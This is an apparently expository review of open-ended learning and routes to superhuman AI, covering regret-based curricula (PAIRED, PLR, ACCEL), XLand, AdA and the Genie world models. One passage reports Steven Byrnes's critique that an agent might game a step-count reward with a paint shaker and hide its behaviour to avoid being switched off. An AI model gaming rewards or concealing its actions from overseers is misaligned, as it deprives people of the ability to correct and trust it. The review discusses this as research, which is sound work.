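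A shortage of training data is by itself weak evidence that superhuman AI must be open-ended. People become experts after reading far less text than developers use to train a language model, so better methods might get more out of existing data.

The other reason is that no dataset of human knowledge includes the theorems and technologies nobody has found yet. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with an agent that learned to reason by imitating people. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago God, three hundred years ago Newton's mechanics and fifty years ago quantum mechanics. People had to form hypotheses, run experiments and change their minds to get from each explanation to the next.

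Astronomers recorded an anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it, so old data can contain the evidence for a new theory. But astronomers still measured the bending of starlight near the Sun to test the theory. A system with fixed data could similarly propose a good hypothesis but have no way to find out whether it was true. Hughes and colleagues therefore want a system to create, refute and refine its own explanations "in interaction with a source of evidence", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch.

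Hughes and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect, in advance, a dataset of past discoveries that would teach a model the skill of discovery. What counts as novel depends on what the system has already produced and on how the observer's beliefs have changed. The dataset would also need a great many artifacts that clearly show novelty and learnability, and they observe that people seldom write down neatly how ideas develop. They accept that such a dataset is possible in principle, because any ASI that is ever built will have consumed some total quantity of data, which somebody could have collected beforehand.

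This is why the paper says the "fastest path to ASI" will combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms and build up its dataset as it goes. It argues that ASI must be open-ended, but only predicts that relying on passive data would be slower. It doesn't estimate the cost of either route.

The best evidence for this argument comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated 100 million more by trial and error and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No one could have collected those proofs in advance at a reasonable cost. However, AlphaProof relied on a program that could determine whether each proof was correct, and most sciences have no equivalent.

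The authors were later less careful to distinguish what an ASI is from how to build one. Rocktäschel discussed both whether superintelligence is attainable and how to reach it in an October 2024 interview, according to the notes to TWIML AI's *Is Artificial Superintelligence Imminent?* (2024). According to the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, the pursuit of ASI "requires a shift" from narrow objectives to open-endedness. This stronger wording presents open-endedness as the only path to ASI rather than the fastest one.

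Hughes put more weight on science in a 2025 talk. According to Air Street Press's *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he argued that an AI that does science must innovate, and that automating innovation requires open-endedness. He described AlphaGo's training as a special case of a general cycle of conjecture, experiment, analysis and theory-building. He proposed a "Popperian AI", named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be refutable. In it, a language model would propose theories, write experiments that could refute them and use the results to improve itself. The proposal is a more specific version of the scientific method in the 2024 paper, and its success depends on how many theories a computer can test by running code.

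### An ASI that people cannot follow

Because open-endedness depends on an observer, a system can lose it by becoming too good. Hughes and colleagues say that systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. An average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero's games, and the same could happen to everyone with an ASI whose work was far enough beyond them. The ASI would beat every human at every task and its results would still surprise people, but it would fail the learnability condition for every human observer.

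Hughes and colleagues accept that an ASI humans could not understand "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". Yet they conclude that progress to ASI requires systems that generate artifacts that are novel and learnable for a human observer. If they mean this to apply to every possible ASI, an incomprehensible one is a counterexample.

They could avoid the problem by choosing another observer. As they point out, an ASI with a larger memory than ours might go on finding its own work both novel and learnable. The claim would then survive but be much less interesting, because people could not check it by testing how well they predict the system, which is one of the paper's recommended tests, and the discoveries might be of no use to anyone.

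They may instead be describing the ASI that people should want. This reading fits much of what they write, including their insistence that human observers come first for safety. It is sensible advice, but it does not follow from the definition of ASI.

How soon people would lose track depends on what they are trying to predict. A doctor who cares only about whether an ASI's new drugs work may keep learning from its record long after chemists have stopped understanding why the drugs work. In the definition's terms, the doctor and the chemists have chosen different loss functions. An ASI could therefore remain open-ended for people in a shallow sense after it had stopped being open-ended in the sense that matters for oversight.

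### The plateau prediction, 2024 to 2026

Hughes and colleagues also believed that the improvement of foundation models by scaling on passive data alone "will soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach ASI. They did not say when the plateau would come or how it would be measured.

AI as a whole did not plateau, so anyone who read the 2024 paper as a forecast that language models would stall was wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, it found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The best score rose from about 142 in December 2024, for OpenAI's o1, to 167 in September 2026, for its GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

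But the gains did not come from passive data alone. OpenAI trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning on its own chains of reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with its R1 model. Testing the forecast would require a series of ever larger models trained only on human data, and the index mostly ranks models that also had reinforcement learning. The rising scores therefore leave the forecast untested. They are better evidence that models improve when they learn from their own attempts, which is a weaker claim than the paper's thesis. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers still has a fixed target, whereas an open-ended system would also have to find new problems.

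Results on unfamiliar tasks are more relevant, because the paper argues that discovery requires adapting to what one has just seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that people can solve without preparation. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that no leading model scored more than about 0.5% when the foundation released the environments that month. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

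This large change in six months weakens any claim that present methods cannot produce adaptation to new situations. The difference between the two September scores also supports the 2024 paper's qualification that a foundation model may do more as part of a suitable system than by itself. But each environment has a goal that somebody set, and a model is finished once it reaches that goal. High scores do not show whether the same model would go on finding new things worth doing.

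New mathematics comes closer to the kind of discovery the argument requires. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to accept them all. The correct ones are strong evidence that AI systems can go beyond their training data. They do not show that the process is open-ended, because a single release cannot show whether new results will keep coming. They also do not show that mathematicians who study the earlier results will find the later ones easier to predict. Cao and Yang would expect AI to succeed in mathematics, because results there can be checked easily and reliably.

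### The era of experience and its critics

Silver and Sutton reach a conclusion close to that of the 2024 paper. They do not cite it, but they thank Tom Schaul, one of its eight authors, for his comments. They expect data from agents' own interactions with the world to outgrow human data and become the main source of improvement. Agents would learn continuously over months or years, and their rewards would come from measurable consequences. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and an educational one from exam results.

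The two papers differ over the role of human judgement. Silver and Sutton object to training in which an expert rates an action before anybody sees its effects, because an agent cannot then discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Hughes and colleagues want a proxy observer, typically a language model that has learned what people find interesting, to guide the search. The same objection applies to this observer, since it learned from human data and may reject a good idea that looks worthless to people now. Hughes and colleagues would probably reply that without such a guide the search would fill up with obscure theorems and useless proteins. In line with his view, Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which uses reinforcement learning with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

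Rewards are the weakest part of the essay. Silver and Sutton expect no shortage of reward signals, because the world is full of quantities such as costs, exam results and energy use. *Echo* (2026), by contrast, argues that agents now working in open settings collect a great deal of experience but have no automatic way to determine whether an action achieved what the user really wanted. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) says that most language agents still learn by imitating experts because they lack reliable rewards. It proposes that agents learn instead from the states their own actions lead to, without any reward.

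Even a reliable signal may be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI that improves itself. The fastest path to ASI may therefore be fast only in fields where evidence can be gathered quickly.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that powerful future AI will be of this kind. His 2025 reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, criticizes Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling it. They propose a neural network that turns a user's goal and signals from the environment into a reward, and then adjusts the reward in response to the user's feedback. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on the user's step count. Byrnes objects that an agent could raise the count by attaching the step tracker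 to a paint shaker.

Today a developer who noticed this would switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently good planner would foresee the intervention and work around it, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. Silver and Sutton hope that people can correct bad rewards by trial and error, but admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes's objection is a reason to solve the control problem before training AI through experience, not a reason to doubt that experience can lead to superhuman AI.

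In the comments under his post, Byrnes says that he, Silver and Sutton mean systems in which reinforcement learning is far more central than in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. In his view, almost all of such a system's behaviour would come from reinforcement learning, whereas today's models get most of theirs from human text. If he is right, the progress of 2025 and 2026 is only indirect evidence for the essay's predictions, and the dangers he describes have not yet been fully tested either.

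Out-of-date experience can also mislead an agent. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested this across six models and five kinds of change. Agents that had done an earlier task themselves then succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 88% for agents given a written history of the task in which a check followed the result. Agents given this history copied its procedure, and 84% of them checked their own first change. Agents with their own experience had not learned to test whether it still applied, and 30% checked their first change. When the written history left out the check, success fell to 58%.

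*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents learn unfamiliar games, describes cases of good and bad learning. In a game about combining gems, an agent using Claude Opus 5 had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. Its instructions for a later round ruled out every higher-level fusion, including combinations it had never tried, and its score levelled off at 83. In a game about serving dishes at banquets, an agent using Kimi K3 compared the dishes that guests had accepted, worked out that sourness did not matter, then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness. Of the two, only the Kimi agent used its experience to choose its next experiment, though these are single cases and not success rates.

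## Choosing the next training task: automatic curricula in XLand

An agent that learns from its own experience gains almost nothing from practicing a task it already solves every time. It also learns little from a task far beyond its ability, because every attempt scores zero and the training algorithm has no way to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The useful tasks lie between these extremes, and they change as the agent improves.

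Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for finding these tasks automatically. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced the name in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), four years before Dennis helped to write the position paper on superintelligence. The designer leaves some of an environment's settings open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and each way of filling them in is a level. A UED method chooses levels to suit the learner's current policy, the learner trains on them, and the method chooses again for the improved policy.

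The simplest method, domain randomisation, picks the settings at random. Random walls rarely form anything like a maze, and the difficulty never adapts to the learner. Another method trains an adversary to make the learner's score as low as possible. It soon learns to wall off the goal, because nobody can score anything in an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues proposed to maximise regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's score:

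$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the level's settings, $U_\theta$ for the expected score on that level, $\pi$ for the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ for the best possible one. Suppose there are three levels to choose from:

| Level | Best agent's score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
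| Frontier | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Random selection would pick each level equally often. The adversary would pick the impossible level, where the learner's score is lowest. Selecting by regret would pick the frontier level, the only one where the learner has room to improve.

### PAIRED: a builder and two agents

In practice nobody knows the best achievable score. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, in a method they call PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). Each round of training has four steps:

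1. A neural network, the builder, lays out a level. In the maze experiments it placed the agent, then the goal, then one wall block at a time.
2. The learner (the "protagonist") and a second agent (the "antagonist") each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The builder and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the learner receives the same number with a minus sign.

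The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero, or for a maze that both agents solve equally well. It gets the most reward for a maze that the antagonist solves and the learner does not. If the agents also score more for finishing sooner, the antagonist does best on short mazes, so the highest reward goes to the easiest maze that the learner still fails. Once the learner masters that maze, the learner's regret disappears, and the builder has to build a harder one.

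Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches a certain equilibrium, the learner's policy is a minimax-regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi^A,\,\theta}\ \big[U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

At the equilibrium, no network must be able to do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the builder and the antagonist together must be making the best possible joint response to the learner. The second condition matters because the pair can get stuck. The builder gets no reward for long mazes until the antagonist can solve them, and the antagonist never learns to solve them if the builder never makes any. Without this condition, the proof shows only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is poor. Dennis and colleagues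 also acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which a minimax-regret policy succeeds at every level where success is possible. Some policy must exist that does so, and the gap between the lowest success score and the highest failure score must be larger than the range of scores within either class. For example, suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds at every solvable level never has a regret above 0.2, whereas a policy that fails at a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out the second policy.

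Both requirements can fail. If successes scored anywhere from 0.3 to 1 and failures scored 0, a policy that always succeeded but slowly could have a regret of 0.7. A faster policy that failed only on a level where the best possible score was 0.3 would have a regret of 0.3, so the rule would select it. Two levels could also look identical but have the prize behind different doors, and the agent might be able to open only one. No policy would then succeed on both levels. Practice cannot remove the resulting regret, so the builder could keep choosing those levels forever.

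Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, with 10 attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. The PAIRED agents clearly outperformed the alternatives but still failed most of the time. Dennis and colleagues also suggested that searching for high-regret levels might reveal an agent's failures before deployment.

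PAIRED's weakness is that it measures the learner against another agent that is still training. Jiang found that on a car-racing task the builder often exploited incidental differences between the two agents and produced simple tracks that favoured the antagonist.

### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritized Level Replay*, or PLR, does without both the builder and the antagonist. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, keeps a list of levels that the learner has played, with a score for how much each might still teach. At the start of each training episode the algorithm either draws a new level at random or replays one from the list. It chooses the level to replay with probability

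$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high scores, $P_C$ favours levels that the learner has not played for a long time, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. $P_C$ is necessary because a level's score is updated only when the learner plays it, and a learner that has improved since then may find the level trivial.

The score usually comes from the learner's own prediction errors. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function $V$, which predicts the reward still to come from a given state. The temporal-difference (TD) error at step $t$ compares that prediction with what happened next:

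$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $s_t$ the state (implementations usually discount later rewards slightly). Large errors suggest that the learner has not yet understood the level. As *TRACED* (2025) explains, a common estimate of regret, positive value loss, averages only the positive errors, on the reasoning that a level which turned out better than expected probably had more to offer. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, uses the learner's best score so far on a level in place of the best achievable score.

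Agents trained with PLR generalised better than agents trained on randomly selected levels in many games in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Jiang reports that PLR significantly narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new levels in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the agent sees.

The original method had no guarantee like PAIRED's. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified it so that the guarantee holds at equilibrium. The learner trains only on levels that the algorithm selects for replay, and plays new levels only so that the algorithm can score them. This discards some experience, but otherwise the learner would train partly on random levels that had not been selected for regret.

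PLR only selects levels, so it depends on random draws to supply good ones, which become rare as the space of levels grows. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also evolves levels. After the learner trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a small change to it, such as adding a wall, and has the learner play the new version without training on it. If the estimated regret is high enough, the edited level joins the list and may later be edited again. Starting with simple levels, ACCEL can build complicated mazes or rough terrain through small changes. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) states the underlying assumption that regret changes gradually as the settings change. This does not always hold, since a single block can seal off the goal in some mazes, but an unsolvable maze should have low estimated regret and drop out.

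ACCEL resembles POET, but it trains one general agent instead of a population of specialists, and it needs only a single desktop graphics card. POET also needed hand-set score thresholds to discard courses that were too easy or too hard, whereas ACCEL filters them out using regret, which requires no knowledge of the task. The minimax-regret guarantee again applies only if training reaches equilibrium.

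### Why random rewards mislead the curriculum

All of these methods depend on an estimate of regret, and chance can distort that estimate. Suppose a fourth level gives a score of 1 or 0 by coin toss, whatever the agent does. Every policy has an expected score of 0.5, so the true regret is zero and the agent has nothing to learn.

PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the learner's average. If the antagonist plays the coin-toss level four times, it has a 15 in 16 chance of getting at least one 1, so its best score averages about 0.94. The learner averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.44. This is at first below the frontier level's 0.7, but once the learner raises its frontier score from 0.2 to 0.5, the regret there falls to 0.4 and the coin-toss level ranks higher. More attempts make the problem worse, since ten raise the estimate to almost 0.5. If the coin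 toss scored 2 or 0, it would rank above the frontier level from the start.

Prediction errors have the same problem. The learner's best possible prediction for the coin toss is 0.5, and the outcome always differs from it by 0.5. Counting only the positive errors halves the average to 0.25, but the average still does not shrink with practice. Errors on the frontier level do fall as the learner improves, so the coin-toss level moves up the list. Theories of curiosity face the same difficulty with the noisy television.

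Comparing the two agents' average scores would remove the bias, since both average 0.5 on the coin toss. Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best score because they found it made the builder's reward less noisy. In a maze without chance, the best score is also a reasonable estimate of what can be achieved. It becomes a problem when levels can contain luck, as most realistic tasks do.

### XLand: training on 700,000 games

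DeepMind applied automatic curricula on a much larger scale in XLand. Stooke and colleagues describe an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the policies of any other players. Worlds consist of floors, ramps and movable objects, and a 9-by-9 grid of tiles alone allows more than $10^{16}$ distinct layouts. A game gives each player a goal made from simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere". In hide and seek, for example, one player earns reward while it can see the other, who earns reward while out of sight. Goals with up to three options of three conditions each allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

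The smoothness of this space matters more than its size. Stooke and colleagues showed that a small change to a game can only slightly change how competitive it is and how hard it is to find a reward, and they found a similar pattern in the worlds. A curriculum can therefore move from tasks the agent has mastered to slightly harder ones, as ACCEL's edits also require.

The training system used reinforcement learning to improve each agent in a population, while an algorithm kept changing the mix of tasks according to the agents' results. Each new generation began by imitating the best of the previous one. According to Stooke and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks was not enough.

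Stooke and colleagues tested the agent, which had trained on 700,000 games, on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of co-players, or 11,746 tasks in all. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek. The agent scored some reward on every test level that people could solve. This is impressive breadth, but scoring some reward is an easy standard to meet, and they say that the agent's behaviours were generally useful rather than optimal for any one task. They also normalised its scores by an estimate of the best result their own trained agents could achieve, so a high score does not mean that the agent played nearly perfectly.

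### AdA: adapting within minutes

The 2023 agent, AdA, had to work out unfamiliar rules while playing. Bauer and colleagues added "production rules" to XLand, which replace some objects with others. One rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they are close together. The rules could be partly or wholly hidden from the player. AdA played the same task several times in a row and remembered earlier attempts, but its network's weights did not change. In one test task, it had to hold a black cube that did not exist at the start. One hidden rule created the cube, and another destroyed the objects needed to make it.

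Bauer and colleagues prepared a pool of 25 billion tasks from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Most would have been too easy or too hard at any given time, so they tried two automatic curricula. The first extended a filter from the 2021 work. AdA and a policy that does nothing each play a new task ten times, and the filter accepts the task only if AdA's scores vary, differ enough from the idle policy's and are not too high.

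The second was a version of PLR with an archive of 1,000 tasks. AdA trained on a task from the archive on one draw in five. Otherwise, the algorithm scored a new random task and added it to the archive if its score was higher than the lowest one there. Bauer and colleagues based the score on TD errors from the last attempt only, because an agent that is still exploring makes large errors even if it is doing the right thing. They also noted that TD errors tend to grow as an agent earns more reward, which could bias the choice of tasks. They compared two alternatives based on AdA's predictions of what would happen next, but neither did better overall.

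Both curricula clearly outperformed random selection, and PLR did better than the filter, especially when AdA had many attempts. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, although neither curriculum explicitly selected for complexity. This is direct evidence that choosing tasks well matters at scale, but it comes from single training runs. Bauer and colleagues justify this by saying that results varied little between runs.

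The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised processors, including a week for a smaller "teacher" agent that AdA imitated at first. Extra attempts improved AdA's final score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks.

To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players and gave each 23 practice tasks, followed by the same 30 hand-written tasks that AdA faced. Each person played a given task with only one set number of attempts, because they would have remembered the task if they had played it again with a different number. Both AdA and the players improved with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few. This supports the claim that AdA adapts about as quickly as people do on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about who plays better,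 because the players reported lag and scores were relative to a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks.

AdA could solve one task that the human players could not, which needed precise handling of eight objects on a high plateau. But the players solved a task that required using one object as a tool to push another, and AdA did not. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. A curriculum can only choose from the tasks in its pool, so AdA had little chance to practise using tools.

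Other experiments tested what limited AdA's performance:

- **Number of tasks.** Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger of two models, which suggests that large models overfit more readily to a small pool.
- **Model size.** Across networks with 41 million to 533 million parameters, larger ones did better after the same number of training steps. When Bauer and colleagues held total computation constant instead, performance peaked at about 141 million parameters.
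- **Help from a teacher.** Without a teacher to imitate, the largest network did much worse than a far smaller one. With a teacher for the first four billion steps, it did clearly better.
- **Complexity of tasks.** When every task took place in an empty room, networks above 112 million parameters began to do worse. With varied worlds, performance kept improving up to at least 175 million. The agents in the two conditions had different teachers, however, so the worlds may not explain the whole difference.

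These results fit the limits on tasks and network size that Hughes and colleagues later blamed for AdA's plateau. But Bauer and colleagues say that AdA "had not reached convergence" after five weeks of training, and present this as a benefit of open-ended learning, whereas Hughes and colleagues cite the same work as an example of novelty running out.

Both descriptions can be true, because an agent may keep raising its scores after it has stopped showing new kinds of ability. Bauer and colleagues also acknowledge that gains had slowed for all the networks in their size comparison. But AdA trained for only four weeks once its teacher was ready, so a plateau after about a month would have begun near the end of the run. The prediction that AdA would soon run out of novelty is plausible, given its fixed pool of tasks, but it is partly an extrapolation.

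### UED in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has focused on how to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. Level generators also struggle to learn which of their many choices made a level useful. The paper proposes a generator that receives feedback more often, along with an estimate based on negative advantages, which indicate actions that turned out worse than the learner expected. In the paper's experiments, the combination consistently beat existing methods, by a margin that grew with the size of the environment.

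Other researchers have stopped using regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by "learnability", which is high when the agent sometimes succeeds but has not mastered the level. This differs from the learnability condition in the 2024 definition of open-endedness. A simple learnability score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero for levels that are impossible or fully mastered. Computing it does not require an estimate of the best achievable score.

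Scoring levels by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, can favor levels decided by chance over levels where the learner could improve. A coin-toss level has a success rate of 0.5, so it gets the maximum score of 0.25, while a frontier level that the learner solves 20% of the time scores only 0.16. To tell the two apart, a curriculum would need to check whether practice raises the success rate, which takes more time than scoring a single attempt.

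*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends UED from choosing levels to choosing pairs of a task and a level, so the goal can change along with the surroundings. XLand had varied both since 2021, but most UED research had kept the goal fixed. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies PLR to levels generated by a learned world model instead of a hand-built simulator.

Adapting the curriculum also has a drawback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's data already changes whenever its policy does. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that an adaptive curriculum adds a second source of change by continually altering the mix of levels. The two sources affect each other, since the levels determine what the agent learns and the agent's results determine the next levels. An early scoring error can therefore influence the data on which the method bases its later scores.

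AdA and POET are both limited to levels within the space their designers described. Better estimates would not remove this limit, because ranking levels cannot add new ones to that space.

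## Generating worlds with Genie

A world model that learns from video how scenes change can avoid that limit, because nobody has to write an encoding that covers every possible wall, ramp and rule. Google DeepMind's Genie models take this approach. They generate a scene one frame at a time from a picture or a description, and change it in response to a player's actions. The first Genie appeared in February 2024, four months before the position paper on superintelligence, and the fourth in October 2026. Their developers have said from the start that they hope to train agents in these worlds, which requires the worlds to do more than look convincing.

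### How the first Genie worked

The internet has plenty of gameplay video, but it seldom records which buttons the players pressed. Earlier world models needed that information. Video generators did not, but they let a user control only the clip as a whole. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set out in *Genie* to get frame-by-frame control from video alone.

The Genie team collected 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games, in which a character seen from the side runs and jumps across ledges. The clips had a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels and ran at 10 frames a second. Many were poor, with menus or a streamer's face in the way. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos by hand, then trained a small classifier on the best and worst of them. The classifier kept 6.8 million clips, which reduced the footage from 244,000 hours to about 30,000. A test model trained on this smaller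 set produced better video than one trained on everything.

The first of Genie's three parts, the video tokeniser, compresses each frame into tokens chosen from a fixed list of 1,024. Each token covers a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, so a frame becomes about 900 tokens, and the 16 frames that Genie handles at once become about 14,400. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normally compares every token with every other, which would be about 207 million pairs here. Genie's version compares tokens within the same frame, then compares each token with those at the same position in other frames. This reduces the number of pairs to about 13 million, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the video instead of its square.

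The second part, the latent action model, works out from the pictures what the player did. During training, an encoder $E$ receives the frames so far and also the next one, and summarises the change as a latent action, a label whose meaning nobody has defined beforehand. A decoder $D$ must then reproduce the next frame from the earlier frames and the labels:

$$a_t = E(x_1,\dots,x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(x_1,\dots,x_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

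Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the latent action and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the reconstruction. If the latent action could be of any size, the encoder could copy the next frame into it. Bruce and colleagues therefore allow only eight latent actions. A choice among eight carries 3 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour frame of this size takes about 346,000 bits. The latent action can therefore encode only the most important change that the earlier frames do not reveal. In a platform game, that is usually whether the character runs, jumps or stands still.

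The method doesn't guarantee that the labels describe the player's actions, because other events, such as an enemy suddenly appearing, are also hard to predict from past frames. The labels probably match actions because the player's movement changes most of the picture in these games. Bruce and colleagues found that a larger set of labels improved the model but made it harder for people and agents to play.

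To measure control, the researchers regenerated each real clip twice, once with labels inferred from the clip and once with random labels, and compared both versions with the original. By the fourth frame, the version with inferred labels was 1.91 decibels closer to the original, so random labels increased the squared error by about 55%. The gap was only 1.33 decibels when the latent action model worked from tokens instead of raw pixels, perhaps because compression had removed some information about movement.

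The third part, the dynamics model, has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters. It predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and latent actions. It learns by filling in tokens hidden at random.

Once training is over, the player takes the place of the encoder:

1. The player supplies a starting image, which the tokeniser converts into tokens.
2. The player chooses one of the eight latent actions by number.
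3. The dynamics model fills in the tokens of the next frame over 25 passes, and the tokeniser turns them back into a picture.
4. The player chooses again, and the process repeats.

The player must find out by trial what each number does, but its meaning stays the same across images. The actions include moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing. Genie could start from sketches and photographs that looked nothing like its training videos. Bruce and colleagues also trained a smaller model on videos of robots, again without action labels. The smaller model's latent actions moved the robot's arm in consistent directions, and it reproduced the way a bag of crisps deforms when the arm grips it.

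The first Genie was far from a usable game. It produced about one frame a second and had a memory of only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at its training rate. Anything that left the screen for longer could look different when it returned.

### Imitating an expert from video

Bruce and colleagues tested whether the latent actions were meaningful outside the training videos. They used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, which Genie had almost certainly never encountered. They took recordings of an expert agent playing it and ignored which buttons the expert had pressed. The latent action model labelled each change in the recordings with one of its eight actions. A new agent then learned to predict the expert's latent action in a given situation.

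To play, the agent still had to turn its latent actions into real button presses. Bruce and colleagues took a small set of recordings that included the expert's true actions and listed the buttons that had accompanied each latent action. When the agent chose a latent action, it pressed a button drawn from that action's list. With as few as 200 labelled examples, it solved the same share of unfamiliar levels as an agent trained on the expert's true actions throughout.

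This is good evidence that the latent actions are consistent, because the list doesn't depend on what is on the screen and can't correct a badly chosen label. But CoinRun is a platform game like those in the training data, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of task. The test also didn't use the dynamics model, the part of Genie that generates worlds. The agent learned from recordings of an ordinary game, and Bruce and colleagues say that training agents inside Genie might "one day" be possible.

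Inferred actions are useful only where nobody has recorded the real ones. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes GenieRedux, an independent re-implementation of Genie tested in CoinRun. One version uses the agent's actual actions, which the simulator already provides, and so avoids errors from inferring them.

### From platform games to Genie 4

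*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, December 2024) presented a successor to Genie that generated 3D worlds from a single image and responded to a keyboard and mouse. Genie 2 is a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. It works on compressed frames and predicts each one from the past frames and the player's latest action. The published examples came from the full model, which was too slow for live play. A distilled version, trained to imitate the full one, ran in real time with lower quality.

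Genie 2 could often redraw parts of the world correctly after they had left the screen. Parker-Holder and colleagues also published a few of its mistakes. In one clip, a ghost appeared in a garden although the player had done nothing, and in another, a character on a slope did parkour instead of snowboarding.

Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), it generates a world from a text description in real time, at 24 frames a second and 720p, which is 64 times as many pixels per frame as the first Genie produced. It can refer back to events up to a minute earlier. Its consistency emerged from training, without the explicit 3D model of the scene that some other methods use to draw each view. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character.

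In January 2026, Google gave some of the public access to Genie through Project Genie, a web app for adult subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in the United States. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) warned in *Project Genie* that generated worlds might not follow real-world physics and that characters could be slow to respond. Sessions lasted at most 60 seconds, and the app left out events that users trigger by typing.

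DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express reported that users could edit a world with typed instructions while exploring it, and that the model generated sound, including dialogue that responds to the user. It also reported improvements in how the model simulates collisions and aerodynamics. Other Google models now help run the simulation. According to the company's *Genie 4* page, Gemini Omni keeps scenes close to real-world appearance and behaviour, and other Gemini models do the reasoning that keeps events coherent.

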